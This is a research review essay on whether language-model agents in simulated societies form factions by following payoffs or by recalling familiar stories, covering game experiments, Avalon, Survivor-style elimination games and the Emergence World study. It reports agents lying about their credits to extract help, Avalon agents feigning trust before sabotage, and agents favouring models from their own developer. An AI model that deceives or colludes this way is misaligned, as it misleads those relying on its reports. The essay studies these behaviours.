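R1-Distill was the only model that got it right, and the only one trained in step-by-step reasoning. It refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Its v was 0.98, compared with a median of 0.61. This is the study's clearest case of an agent following incentives when they conflicted with a familiar result. But R1-Distill is one small model, distilled from a larger one, and it completed only part of the tests, so the study can't establish that reasoning training was the cause.

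Qwen3-32B's behavior in this game looks most like recall. It had no cut-off in the original version but had one at 30 in the new version, close to the human value. It therefore accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have paid 40.

Other models fit neither account. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Someone who saw only its acceptance rate in the original game could have called it a rational maximiser.

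In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always had the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. It gained nothing by defecting, so it had most likely learned that players defect at the end. A last-day betrayal like Petra's could come from the same habit. Only three of ten models defected in the last round without an incentive, so the habit was not general.

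The models also poorly reproduced many results that were probably in their training data. In human experiments, letting players pay to punish freeloaders raises contributions to the shared pot. Among the nine models that allowed the comparison, this option lowered final contributions in four. Bin Tareaf also tested separately whether the models recognised each experiment, and recognition did not predict their behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg's questions therefore show what the models can recall, but not that they used that information.

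### The control that changed the explanation

SILICA's naming game at first seemed to be strong evidence of recall. Six models formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of them, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions. They had agreed without negotiating, which suggested that they had retrieved the answer.

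However, every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and all five models had chosen the first name on the list. The program also filled in the first name when a reply was unreadable. The agreement could therefore have come from the order of the list rather than from the game.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The same five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. A sixth, Gemma 2, needed 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. He concluded that the agents did negotiate once they lost the shared cue, but that they also shared a preference for certain names, since most models settled on the same name as before. Even the slowest model converged about twice as fast as the classical naming game, which typically takes 2,076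 interactions.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the names for each agent at every interaction, so list order can't explain their result. But their agents did show the same kind of shared preference when they could choose from the whole alphabet. They overwhelmingly chose A first, and the group settled on it.

The version that rewards mismatching tests more directly whether agents follow incentives. Bin Tareaf reports that this reward did not reverse convention formation, and treats the result as a sign that the finding is robust. But it is also evidence against the idea that agents group together for strategic reasons. If agents kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, they weren't following the payoffs. They could have avoided a match nine times in ten by choosing one of the ten names at random.

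Some changes had large effects even though they gave the agents no new information about the game. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming any conventions, the same kind of format effect that Ye and colleagues found. Overall, changes to presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes to content did in 56 of 111.

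Changes to persona content disrupted behavior the most. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which had always cooperated without it. In the naming game, the same persona took Llama 3.1 from never forming a convention to always forming one. An agent that wants points has a reason to match its partner's choice, so the persona may have supplied a goal, as in the earlier persona experiments.

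SILICA is limited evidence about current agents. Its models are small, and the shuffled-name results for some of them come from three runs. Bin Tareaf was the only author and had no independent analyst check the code. He compared the models with average results from human experiments, mostly on Western participants. His agents played games with fixed rules and pairings, so they could not form factions.

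### Do agents recognise the experiments they are in?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for the recognition problem across the field by collecting 42 papers that simulate societies with language models and judging the 34 whose set-ups they could inspect. Their six principles are that agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, have memory, act without leading instructions and not know the experiment's purpose, and that researchers should compare the results with real human data.

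The paper reports that 90.7% of studies broke at least one principle, but also that three of the 34 complied fully, which means 31 of 34, or 91.2%, did not. No whole number of papers out of 34 or 42 gives 90.7%. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the conclusion. One of the three compliant studies was Generative Agents, which simulated the town with the Valentine's Day party. Its residents had so many possible actions that the models couldn't identify what the researchers were testing.

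To test recognition, Zhou and colleagues gave the instructions from all 34 papers to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B. A model succeeded if it named the social phenomenon and described how it works. The models succeeded in 81 of 170 pairs of model and paper (47.6%). All five models recognised some experiments and no model recognised others, so 47.6% is not the share of experiments that are recognisable.

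The 65.3% figure for steering needs similar care. It is how often the same five models judged that a paper's instructions pushed agents towards the expected result. When the researchers coded the papers themselves, they found this problem in only about half. They note that the models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions, which human experts consider a legitimate way to make agents differ.

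They then repeated five experiments with the suspected flaws removed:

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages became distorted faster |
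| Following the herd | Peers talked instead of appearing as vote counts | Conformity shrank, and sometimes disappeared |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked to each other and didn't see friend counts | The expected pattern became clearer |

The herd effect vanished or reversed in some conditions, but the fake-news and friendship results shrank and the network result grew stronger. The paper's summary, that collective phenomena often vanish or reverse, therefore fits only some of its results. The reproductions that name a model also used old ones, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini.

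The experiment on friends and enemies comes closest to studying factions. Balance theory holds that groups of three tend towards certain "balanced" patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original set-up, three agents saw exactly who liked whom and decided whether to change their own likes and dislikes. Some cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which is unusually direct evidence of recall. When the agents had to infer relationships from conversation, balanced groups became much less common.

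But this change removed information as well as a clue about the experiment. An agent that doesn't know whether the other two are enemies can't easily side with one against the other, whatever its motive. Balance still occurred, and the 34.4% rate may still be a strong tendency. Each trial began from one of the 64 possible arrangements of likes and dislikes, and only five of those (8%) are balanced if balance requires feelings to be mutual, as the paper's definition implies.

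### Naming the experiment and changing its content

A cleaner way to test recognition is to give agents the same task and information, and tell only some of them which experiment it is. An unreviewed preprint from August 2026 did this with named prompts, which identified the psychology experiment, and blind prompts, which presented the same task as routine. Each task also had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented material. A model that responds only to the name should behave differently under named and blind prompts. If a model has memorised the textbook case, it should show the effect there but not with the invented material.

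One task was Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and decide whether to go along. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the blind version, where the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, or 39.2% if the material was invented. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either version.

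When the prompt gave it an agreeable persona and named the experiment, the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones, as we would expect if it remembered the particular experiment. gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% in textbook trials to 85.8% in invented ones. It may have learned a more general idea of how people behave in conformity experiments, or it may have taken the name as an instruction to conform. Giving the experiment a deliberately wrong name would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint did not include that test.

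The comparison with blind prompts shows how easily a researcher could overstate social pressure among agents. But the conforming majority's replies were scripted, and most of the preprint's other tasks used only gpt-oss-120B. The effect of a name on a society whose agents choose their own allies remains untested.

### A faction plot with the wrong payoffs

The same methods would work for a faction story. In a common plot, two weak nobles, A and B, unite against a powerful duke, C. Suppose A must ally with either B or C. With the usual payoffs, A gets 6 points for choosing B and 4 for choosing C, and the contrary payoffs swap these numbers.

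The experimenter also invents a setting with the same structure, in which three guilds on a floating city tune bells that steer the wind, and C's guild owns most of them. That story is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the model may still recognise the pattern of two weak parties and a strong one.

| Setting and payoffs | Agent following payoffs | Agent recalling court stories | Agent recalling that the weak unite |
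|---|---|---|---|
| Court, usual | B | B | B |
| Court, contrary | C | B | B |
| Bells, usual | B | No prediction | B |
| Bells, contrary | C | No prediction | B |

The last row is the most informative because it removes the familiar surface and makes the familiar alliance lose points. It also addresses Barrie and Törnberg's worry that disguise alone leaves the structure recognisable. If A still chooses B in that row, the model may be applying a general plot to any weak and strong parties.

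A single pair of payoffs would leave the same ambiguity as a single ultimatum offer, so the experimenter can fix the payoff for allying with B at 6 and offer 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 or 10 for joining C. An agent following payoffs switches to C once the offer exceeds 6, while an agent with some attachment to the plot might stay with B until the offer reaches 9. Because half of the offers are above 6 and half below, an agent that always chooses the same partner gets the higher payoff only half the time. It therefore can't pass as strategic, as it could with the ultimatum schedule.

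Each agent should see the possible allies in a random order, since listing them in a fixed order misled Bin Tareaf at first. The prompt can also describe the experiment as a study of whether the weak unite against the strong in some runs, and of whether they join the strong in others. If an agent's choice follows this description while the payoffs stay the same, the agent is responding to the experimenter's apparent expectations.

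The rules also have to remove any incentive to follow the plot. Weak parties often avoid a powerful ally because it may turn on them later, so an agent that chooses B over C's better offer could be responding to that risk rather than repeating the story. The prompt should therefore state that C can't break the agreement or take the points back, and that A will make no further choices.

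## Experiments on whom agents side with

In most experiments so far, the experimenter assigned each agent a partner and measured how the agent treated it. Factions depend on an earlier choice of whom to side with. Researchers have measured that choice in quizzes, simulated social networks, team-forming tasks and elimination games.

### Trusting a peer with a similar persona

The strategic account would have trouble explaining agents that favour their own kind when they gain nothing by it. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Truth or Tribe*, using groups of three. One agent, the subject, has a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees the answers of two peers who disagree with each other, and gives a final answer. One peer has a persona similar to the subject's, such as a data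 scientist, and the other has a different one, such as an artist. The prompt offers no points, and the peers are only scripted lines of text, so they can't return a favour.

A language model wrote the peers' personas at six levels of similarity to the subject's, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". The researchers treated the top three levels as the subject's in-group. In one version both peers were wrong, and the in-group effect is the share of initially correct subjects that switched to the similar peer's answer minus the share that switched to the dissimilar peer's.

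These results are for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The gap is the difference in similarity between the two peers, and the accuracy figures are for the largest gap.

| Model | In-group effect, smallest gap | In-group effect, largest gap | Accuracy, both peers wrong | Accuracy, only dissimilar peer right | Accuracy, only similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 points | 20.8 points | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
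| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 points | 20.3 points | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 points | 35.5 points | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the similar peer greatly helped all three models, but one from the dissimilar peer raised GPT-4o's score by 5 points and did not improve DeepSeek's.

When the researchers hid the peers' personas but kept their answers, the in-group effect fell close to zero, so the persona text caused it. They also showed agents a single peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8% when the peer was dissimilar. Across six benchmarks and three models, this difference was only 2 to 12 percentage points. Most of the deference did not depend on similarity, which mattered more when agents had to choose between two peers.

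This looks like role-play, but an agent could also be treating similarity as evidence that an adviser is reliable. A software engineer may reasonably think that a data scientist reasons more reliably than an artist. The effect was larger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects), which fits this explanation because an unsure agent has more reason to look for a reliable source. Lei and colleagues reject it because the bias also appeared in questions with no single right answer, but an agent can still consider some advisers more sensible than others on such questions. A better test would give an artist a physics question and have another artist disagree with a physicist.

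Telling GPT-4o not to let a shared background influence its judgement reduced the bias more than two longer procedures that made the model argue both sides or consult imaginary advisers. A bias that one sentence can weaken may not last long in a society where agents lose out by following the wrong ally. The models also had to answer without reasoning, and none of the three is recent.

### Removing party loyalties

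Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, measured ties in a much larger group of 500 gpt-4o-mini agents on an imitation of Twitter. The agents' personas came from answers to an American election survey. At each step an agent read ten posts, half of them chosen to favour the opposing party, and could repost one, share a headline or do nothing. An agent that reposted a post then saw its writer's biography and decided whether to follow them.

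The researchers removed three layers of political identity, one after another: the list of people and institutions the agent loves or hates, its party, and its vote in 2020. Agents kept their general liberal or conservative outlook. The outcome was the E-I index:

E-I = (links between parties − links within parties) / (all links)

A network in which 10 of 100 links cross party lines has an index of −0.8. With full personas, the agents formed almost no cross-party links. Michailidis and Santos compare this result with Twitter data in which 20% to 33% of partisan following crosses party lines, which corresponds to an index between −0.60 and −0.34.

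Removing the layers from the public biographies alone made no significant difference. When the researchers also removed them from the agents' own persona prompts, cross-party links increased. The increase was significant once they had removed both the love-and-hate lists and the party, and it grew when they removed the vote too. Agents earned nothing by following someone, so the strategic account gives no basis for predicting whom they would follow. The segregation came at least partly from the persona text, much of which was close to instruction, such as "You hate Donald Trump".

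The result still needs a control for the prompt's format and length. Ye and colleagues changed how far GPT-5.2 agents kept to their own side in a similar network just by rewriting bullet points as prose, and removing three layers also shortens the persona. Michailidis and Santos call their results preliminary, and they ran each setting ten times with one small model from 2024.

### Labels and similarity scores

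In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Lei and colleagues based their design on his work but replaced his arbitrary groups with similar personas. Party and profession carry a lot of meaning, so the experiment did not test whether a meaningless label is enough to make agents favour their own group.

The model-family labels in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* come closer. In its Exclusion task, every agent votes each round to remove another agent, and an agent is removed if it gets enough votes. The agents win if few enough of them remain by the deadline. Which agents are removed doesn't matter to the group, as long as enough of them vote for the same target. A split along family lines is therefore hard to interpret, because "vote out the other family" is also a convenient way to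 agree on a target.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) replaces the label with a number. In one version, agents learn before a game that their partner's decision-making is a certain percentage similar to their own, based on both agents' answers to a benchmark. The paper finds that such signals can induce cooperation. But a similarity score can be a reason to cooperate even without loyalty, because a partner who thinks alike may make the same choice. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability p in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the partner's. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3p and defecting has an expected value of p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers dispute whether this is a rational way to choose. An experiment closer to Tajfel's would give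 agents random percentages and tell them that the percentages are random.

### Teams with calculated values

In the coalition study by Guo and colleagues, the agents instead had payoffs but no rivalries. Six agents, two on each of three models from 2024, sorted themselves into teams, and one agent could change teams in each round. An episode ended when no agent would change teams or after 30 rounds. Each of the six conditions had 400 episodes.

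They estimated each agent's skill at mathematics, facts and logic from 100 questions per subject. For a team of k members, the value was:

value = average of the best score in each skill − 0.15 × k^1.3

The last term is the cost of coordination, and members share the value equally.

To check whether a final grouping was stable, the researchers asked every agent whether it would prefer any other team, or being alone, to its current place. They asked three times and took the majority answer. The stability rates given earlier therefore count episodes in which no agent said it wanted to move, though some agents might still have gained by moving.

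The formula implies that every agent would have gained by working alone. The weakest agent has an average score of 0.66 and a coordination cost of 0.15, so it gets 0.51 alone. The best pair has a combined score of 0.75 and a cost of 0.37, which leaves 0.38, or 0.19 each. Members of larger teams get even less. The only Nash-stable grouping is six agents working separately, yet the average team had 2.1 members with the prompt that guided the agents' reasoning.

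This doesn't show that the agents were acting out a story about teamwork. Their prompt listed the members' skills but asked them to assess the coordination costs, and their estimates may have been too low. They may also have cared more about correct answers than about the formula. The mixed society was 81% accurate, compared with 68% to 76% for societies built on one model, so an agent that wanted the right answer could have had a good reason to join a team.

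With the same prompt, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten, so the method may work poorly for a group as large as a town. The agents had skills and slightly different working styles but no friends or enemies, so they had no loyalties that could conflict with the payoffs.

### Reputation in Avalon

In Avalon, a good majority tries to complete three of five missions while a secret evil minority tries to sabotage them. The rules assign the sides, but players still choose whom to trust, because a leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the game to study collaboration and confrontation between agents. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) gave agents memory of earlier games.

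Five GPT-5.1 agents, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, played 50 games in a row. The program drew new roles for each game and revealed them at the end. Each agent then wrote notes about the others, which it could read in later games. After 20 games, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in the notes. Alice had 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. In the next 30 games, Alice and Diana filled 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 filled by Bob and Eve. The difference was 38% when leaders' picks of themselves were excluded.

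Since the roles were random, a player's loyalty in one game didn't predict its loyalty in the next. An agent trying to win should have used the notes only to recognise how each player behaves in each role. Some notes could have helped with that, since agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they wrote this after learning his role, so it may have been hindsight.

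Favourable words also depended on which roles the agents happened to draw. Alice may have had a better reputation than Eve only because she drew good roles more often in the first 20 games. If she also drew them more often in the next 30, she would have joined more teams for that reason alone.

The names are another problem because each player kept the same one throughout. If the list of players was alphabetical, Alice was always first, a position that misled Bin Tareaf's models. In cryptography textbooks, Alice and Bob are the honest correspondents and Eve is the eavesdropper, which would fit Eve's low standing but not Bob's. Since the comparison rests on two pairs of players in one tournament, it can't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of roles, names or position. It would help to give Alice's record to Eve halfway through, and to compare team choices with those in games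 where agents had no memory.

Ellawela also found that evil players with more time to reason more often let an early mission succeed before sabotaging a later one. They did so in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. Building trust before betraying it is a sensible plan, but it is also a familiar tactic that human players call the "sleeper agent", and the prompt had told evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy. More reasoning could have helped the agents to plan, or to play the traitor more convincingly.

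### Elimination games

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) studied a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents with anonymous labels play five rounds. In each round, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. The records cover 999 games and 49 models.

Alliances are easy to find in the sample game that Murphy published. Two players agreed not to vote against each other in their first private talk, before anyone had made a speech. By the third round, three players were voting together against a fourth, whose ally voted against one of the three. That ally was eliminated next, and then two of the remaining three voted out the third.

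The rules forced the betrayal in the last vote, whatever the agents' motives. One of the two had earlier exchanged promises with both of its companions, and when three players are left and each must vote against another, a player with two promises must break one. Which promise it breaks is more informative, because a player that wants to win should keep the companion it is more likely to beat in the final vote.

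The early pact also fits both accounts, since it removes one possible vote against each partner and is how contestants on *Survivor* usually begin. Some models in Murphy's records are good at winning. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when equal players would each win about 14%, and it received no reward beyond the win itself. This weakens the objection that agents aren't skilled enough to be strategic, but a skilled player can win through good speeches as well as good alliances.

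Replacing the final vote with a random draw between the last two players would test the alliances more directly. At present, eliminated players choose the winner, so a player has to avoid offending those it helps to eliminate. With a random draw, agents that follow incentives should care less about the goodwill of eliminated players and break promises more readily, while agents copying the show should behave much as before.

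Eliminated players cast the final vote and can no longer win, so it also tests whether agents favour models from their own developer when they gain nothing by it. When the finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than other voters were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists. For Anthropic finalists it was 3.7 points and not statistically significant.

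The labels gave no hint of who had made each model, so the voters weren't responding to a name. Models from one developer may write alike and find each other's arguments persuasive. They may also have allied earlier in the game, so voters may have been supporting old partners. The records could help separate these explanations by showing whether the preference persists among voters who had no pact with either finalist. Murphy's calculation adjusts for the average popularity of each developer's finalists but not for the strength of individual models. If the preference is real, hiding model names will not always stop agents from favoring models from their own developer.

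### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers fight over territory. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no promise is binding. Incentives are unusually easy to observe, because the board shows which neighbour has left a border undefended. But people have also written for decades about which countries usually ally and when to betray an ally. A model playing Russia might therefore ally with Turkey because the position favours it or because a strategy guide recommends it.

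Win records can't show whether agents are following incentives or acting out stories. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticises earlier work for concentrating on how games end. It uses a language model to label the tactics in negotiations and relates those tactics to success. This gives more detail about how agents bargain, but a tactic associated with success can still be part of a familiar story.

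*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful tool for this question. Its software describes the board in text clearly enough for a 24-billion-parameter model to finish a game without special training. The paper also introduces Critical State Analysis, a procedure for studying key moments of a game repeatedly and in depth. An experimenter could use it on a position where France gains by attacking its ally Germany, then move one German army so that the attack would fail, keeping the earlier messages the same. If France attacked only in the first position, its alliance depended on the board. If it attacked in both, it may have been following the usual plot or may have misread the board. Giving the countries invented names would show how much the model relied on remembered alliances.

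### Crossing payoffs with loyalties

The missing experiment would independently vary what each partner is worth and whom the personas favour, in a group large enough to form factions. It could use eight agents, four from House Ash and four from House Elm. In each round, the agents exchange messages and then each names a partner. Two agents that name each other form a pair and split its value equally.

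The experimenter would use three sets of payoffs. In the first, a pair from the same house earns 12 and a mixed pair earns 8. In the second, every pair earns 10. In the third, a pair from the same house earns 8 and a mixed pair earns 12. The prompt would list the value of every pair by name, so that agents could compare partners without knowing about the houses.

There would also be three kinds of persona. Some agents would have biographies describing a long feud between the houses. Others would learn only that a coin toss had put them in Ash or Elm, which is Tajfel's test. The rest would hear nothing about houses. An agent has three housemates among seven possible partners, so random choices would favour its own house 43% of the time. The accounts predict these shares of choices within the house:

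| Account and persona | Same house pays more | All pairs pay the same | Mixed pairs pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, any persona | 100% | No prediction | 0% |
| Role-play, feud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Role-play, coin toss | At least 43% | At least 43% | At least 43% |
| Role-play, no houses | 43% | 43% | 43% |

The column on the right matters most, because there an agent that stays loyal to its house gets 4 points instead of 6.

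Even that choice could be strategic if the agent expects everyone else to refuse outsiders, since naming a partner who won't name it back earns nothing. In some runs, the experimenter should replace the other seven agents with programs that accept any offer, and tell the remaining agent about the change. If it still chooses its own house, the expectation of being refused can't be the reason.

A faction also has to last, so each society could run for 20 rounds. After round ten, experimenters could swap the first and third sets of payoffs and announce the change to everyone. Factions that depend on payoffs should regroup within a few rounds, while those that depend on the feud should stay as they are. Agents may also stay with old partners to avoid retaliation, so experimenters should hide who chose whom in some societies.

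Three sets of payoffs, three kinds of persona and five prompt formats, with 30 runs of each combination, would make 1,350 societies. With eight agents and 20 rounds per society, that would be 216,000 choices, only slightly more than Han and colleagues collected for their study of payoff scales.

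## Observations of open-ended agent societies

In the experiments so far, agents mostly chose from a short list of actions in a game with stated payoffs. Factions in a large society would form under looser conditions, where agents can approach anyone, set their own goals and keep meeting for weeks. Several research groups have built and observed such societies. The payoffs in them are too complex to calculate, so it is easier to see that an alliance formed than to work out why.

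### Two early towns

In two influential agent societies, agents spread ideas and activities among themselves, but prompts had supplied much of what they spread. In Smallville, the town in Generative Agents (2023), a party began with a user's prompt. In Project Sid (2024), which ran for four hours in Minecraft, a religion began with priests whom the researchers had prompted to convert others. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, report that Project Sid's developers tested specialisation by checking whether agents took up roles that matched the traits in their profiles.

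### Five worlds with the same cast

The fullest recent observation comes from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. They ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Each world had more than 40 locations, over 120 tools (the actions an agent can take), live news and weather, and a town hall where agents could propose and vote on laws. The ten characters had the same names, roles and rules in every world, and only the models differed. Four worlds ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four.

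| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number | 55–85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few | High |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | None cast |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any world | About 55% |

Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arsons. The totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the study, and some differ from the paper's. In the paper, the mixed world's crimes add up to 237. The web page also gives Grok's approval rate as between 55% and 85%, and lists the Claude world rather than the mixed one as the most active in civic life. These differences don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

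Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude world's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may account for part of it. A proposal needs the support of seven of the ten agents, including its proposer, so it passes automatically once six others have voted for it. If voting then closes, up to three opponents never get to vote. The Claude world recorded 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six that would end a vote. A steady minority of three could therefore have existed without lowering the approval rate much.

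### What the prompts suggested

Several features of Emergence World favour the role-play account, including the agents' assigned roles. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to "manufacture productive conflict", treat complacency as the enemy and use physical confrontations. Flora, the resource strategist, was told to push for taxes and penalties, and to use her resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". An agent with such a prompt could start a faction with little or no incentive from the environment.

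The agents' words often echoed these instructions. On the first day of the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back, shouting "punch the complacency out!" About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor with a remark about tax evaders and then stole his credits. In the Claude world, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others voted it into law. Flora's role seems to have led to the theme of taxation in both worlds, while the model determined whether Flora pursued it by theft or by legislation.

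All five worlds had the same role descriptions, so those cannot explain the difference between 0 crimes and 683. In *ANIMASK*'s formula, the persona's pull, q, stayed the same, while the model's own tendency, w, changed. The prompts did differ in one line, which told each agent what model its "brain" ran on. An agent told that it runs on Grok could conceivably act out what it has read about Grok's reputation, though nobody has tested this.

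The platform also let agents label their ties to one another with any of 20 preset relationship types, including rival, best friend and romantic partner. The harness put those labels into later prompts under headings such as close bonds and tensions, so an agent that once chose "rival" would keep reading that it had a rival. Gemini's agents labelled 43 of the 90 possible ties (A's label for B and B's for A count separately) and used nine types. Claude's labelled about a third of the ties with only five types, and GPT-5-mini's labelled about one tie in total.

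Even the tool descriptions included directions for playing a character. The one for arson called it an extreme crime, to use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This was meant as a prohibition, but it also describes for the model the sort of character who burns buildings.

In the Gemini world, agents held long philosophical exchanges and built up shared narratives that matched nothing in the simulation's records. Akkil and colleagues give the example of agents boasting that they had rewritten the credit ledger, which no tool allowed. A false boast like this may be a bluff to gain influence rather than just storytelling. All ten Gemini agents stayed alive for 15 days, so they also kept doing what they needed to survive.

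The best-known story from the study is a romance. ThePrint reports that two agents running on Gemini, Mira and Flora, named each other as romantic partners and grew disturbed by the failure of their government. Emergence AI adds that Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal, and wrote in her diary that this was the only act left that "preserves coherence". The pair almost certainly lived in the mixed world, because the Gemini world lost nobody. There they committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's table, including 53 arsons. (Elsewhere the paper credits Flora alone with 56.)

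Only 20 of the 216 crimes were thefts, the one kind that brought in credits, up to ten at a time. Another 143 appear to be punches and threats. A punch could restore an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to keep topped up, but so could a legal hug. Arson closed a building for four hours and brought no direct reward. An agent might still burn a building to hurt a rival who used it, but two agents intent on surviving would probably have stolen more and burned less. An agent intent on surviving also would not vote for its own removal. Of everything in the study, this alliance looks most like two agents continuing a story together.

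### What the agents stood to gain

Agents in Emergence World also have a strategic reason to form factions, because they need credits to survive. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and earns more mainly by pitching its achievements to its peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. A group that always voted for its own members' pitches could therefore keep itself alive at everyone else's expense.

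The town hall gives agents a second reason to form alliances, because its votes can redistribute credits and punish or delete an agent. Passing a proposal takes seven of the ten agents, so any four can block it. The strategic account would therefore predict voting blocs of at least four, especially once proposals began to move credits. The mixed world's low approval rate is consistent with such blocs, but ten agents who disagreed at random would also produce a low rate, and the study's indicators count votes without showing who voted with whom.

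The clearest sign that agents responded to incentives comes from the peaceful Claude world. Agents there told their peers that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such false claims, more than in any other world. That number overstates how often agents lied, because one lie sent to five peers counts as five, and all 29 of the Claude world's flagged deceptions came from about six episodes. Still, claiming to have no credits is a sensible way to get some from kind neighbours. The rules forbade deception, but lying didn't require a special tool, so it triggered no warning like the one agents saw whenever they considered theft.

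A similar lie in the Grok world is harder to explain as strategy. Mira announced that she was dying and needed one more credit while she held about 15, and she never recharged. If her energy was really close to zero, she could have saved herself at any time; otherwise, she was collecting credits she didn't use. She may have begged only because that is what a desperate character does.

Agents also offered deals far more often than they completed them. In the Grok world, they offered to buy votes roughly 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five worlds, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades. In one, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals and no credits changed hands. In the other, the recipient publicly returned the money. No bribe went through. We would expect this gap if the agents were playing politicians, but it could also reflect a sound distrust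 of unenforceable promises, or incompetence, since some promised payments never arrived.

The GPT-5-mini world is the strongest evidence against a strategic reading. Its agents let their energy run out despite a warning in capital letters that they would die without it. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes this as forgetting to prioritise survival. The rules may have been too complicated for the model, since agents had to recharge at a particular location and their income depended on other agents' votes. In the simpler Energy Society, even smaller models kept themselves running for 30 days. Role-play doesn't explain the deaths either, because settlers in a story who had been told they were starving would normally look for food. These agents seem to fit Bin Tareaf's suggestion that some agents may simply fail to respond to their situation.

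### Alliances and contagion in the mixed world

The mixed world had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Its other notable partnership was between the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Lovely cited one of Kade's in-world research papers in her own study, registered numerical predictions in advance and built a brick monument to the dead. The two also wrote a welcome letter to Lux, a new resident whose creation the town hall had approved. The survivors spent days preparing for Lux's arrival, but Lux never appeared. Kade and Lovely argued in the letter that a fourth member would make the group more robust, so even this episode mixes a practical reason with an elaborate fiction.

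Both partnerships were between agents running on the same model, although only 8 of the 45 possible pairs shared a model. Agents may be more easily persuaded by others on the same model, which the final votes in Murphy's *Agent Island* weakly support, or they may have chosen partners by the model names in their prompts. The pattern could also mean nothing, because researchers and reporters singled out these two pairs afterwards as interesting.

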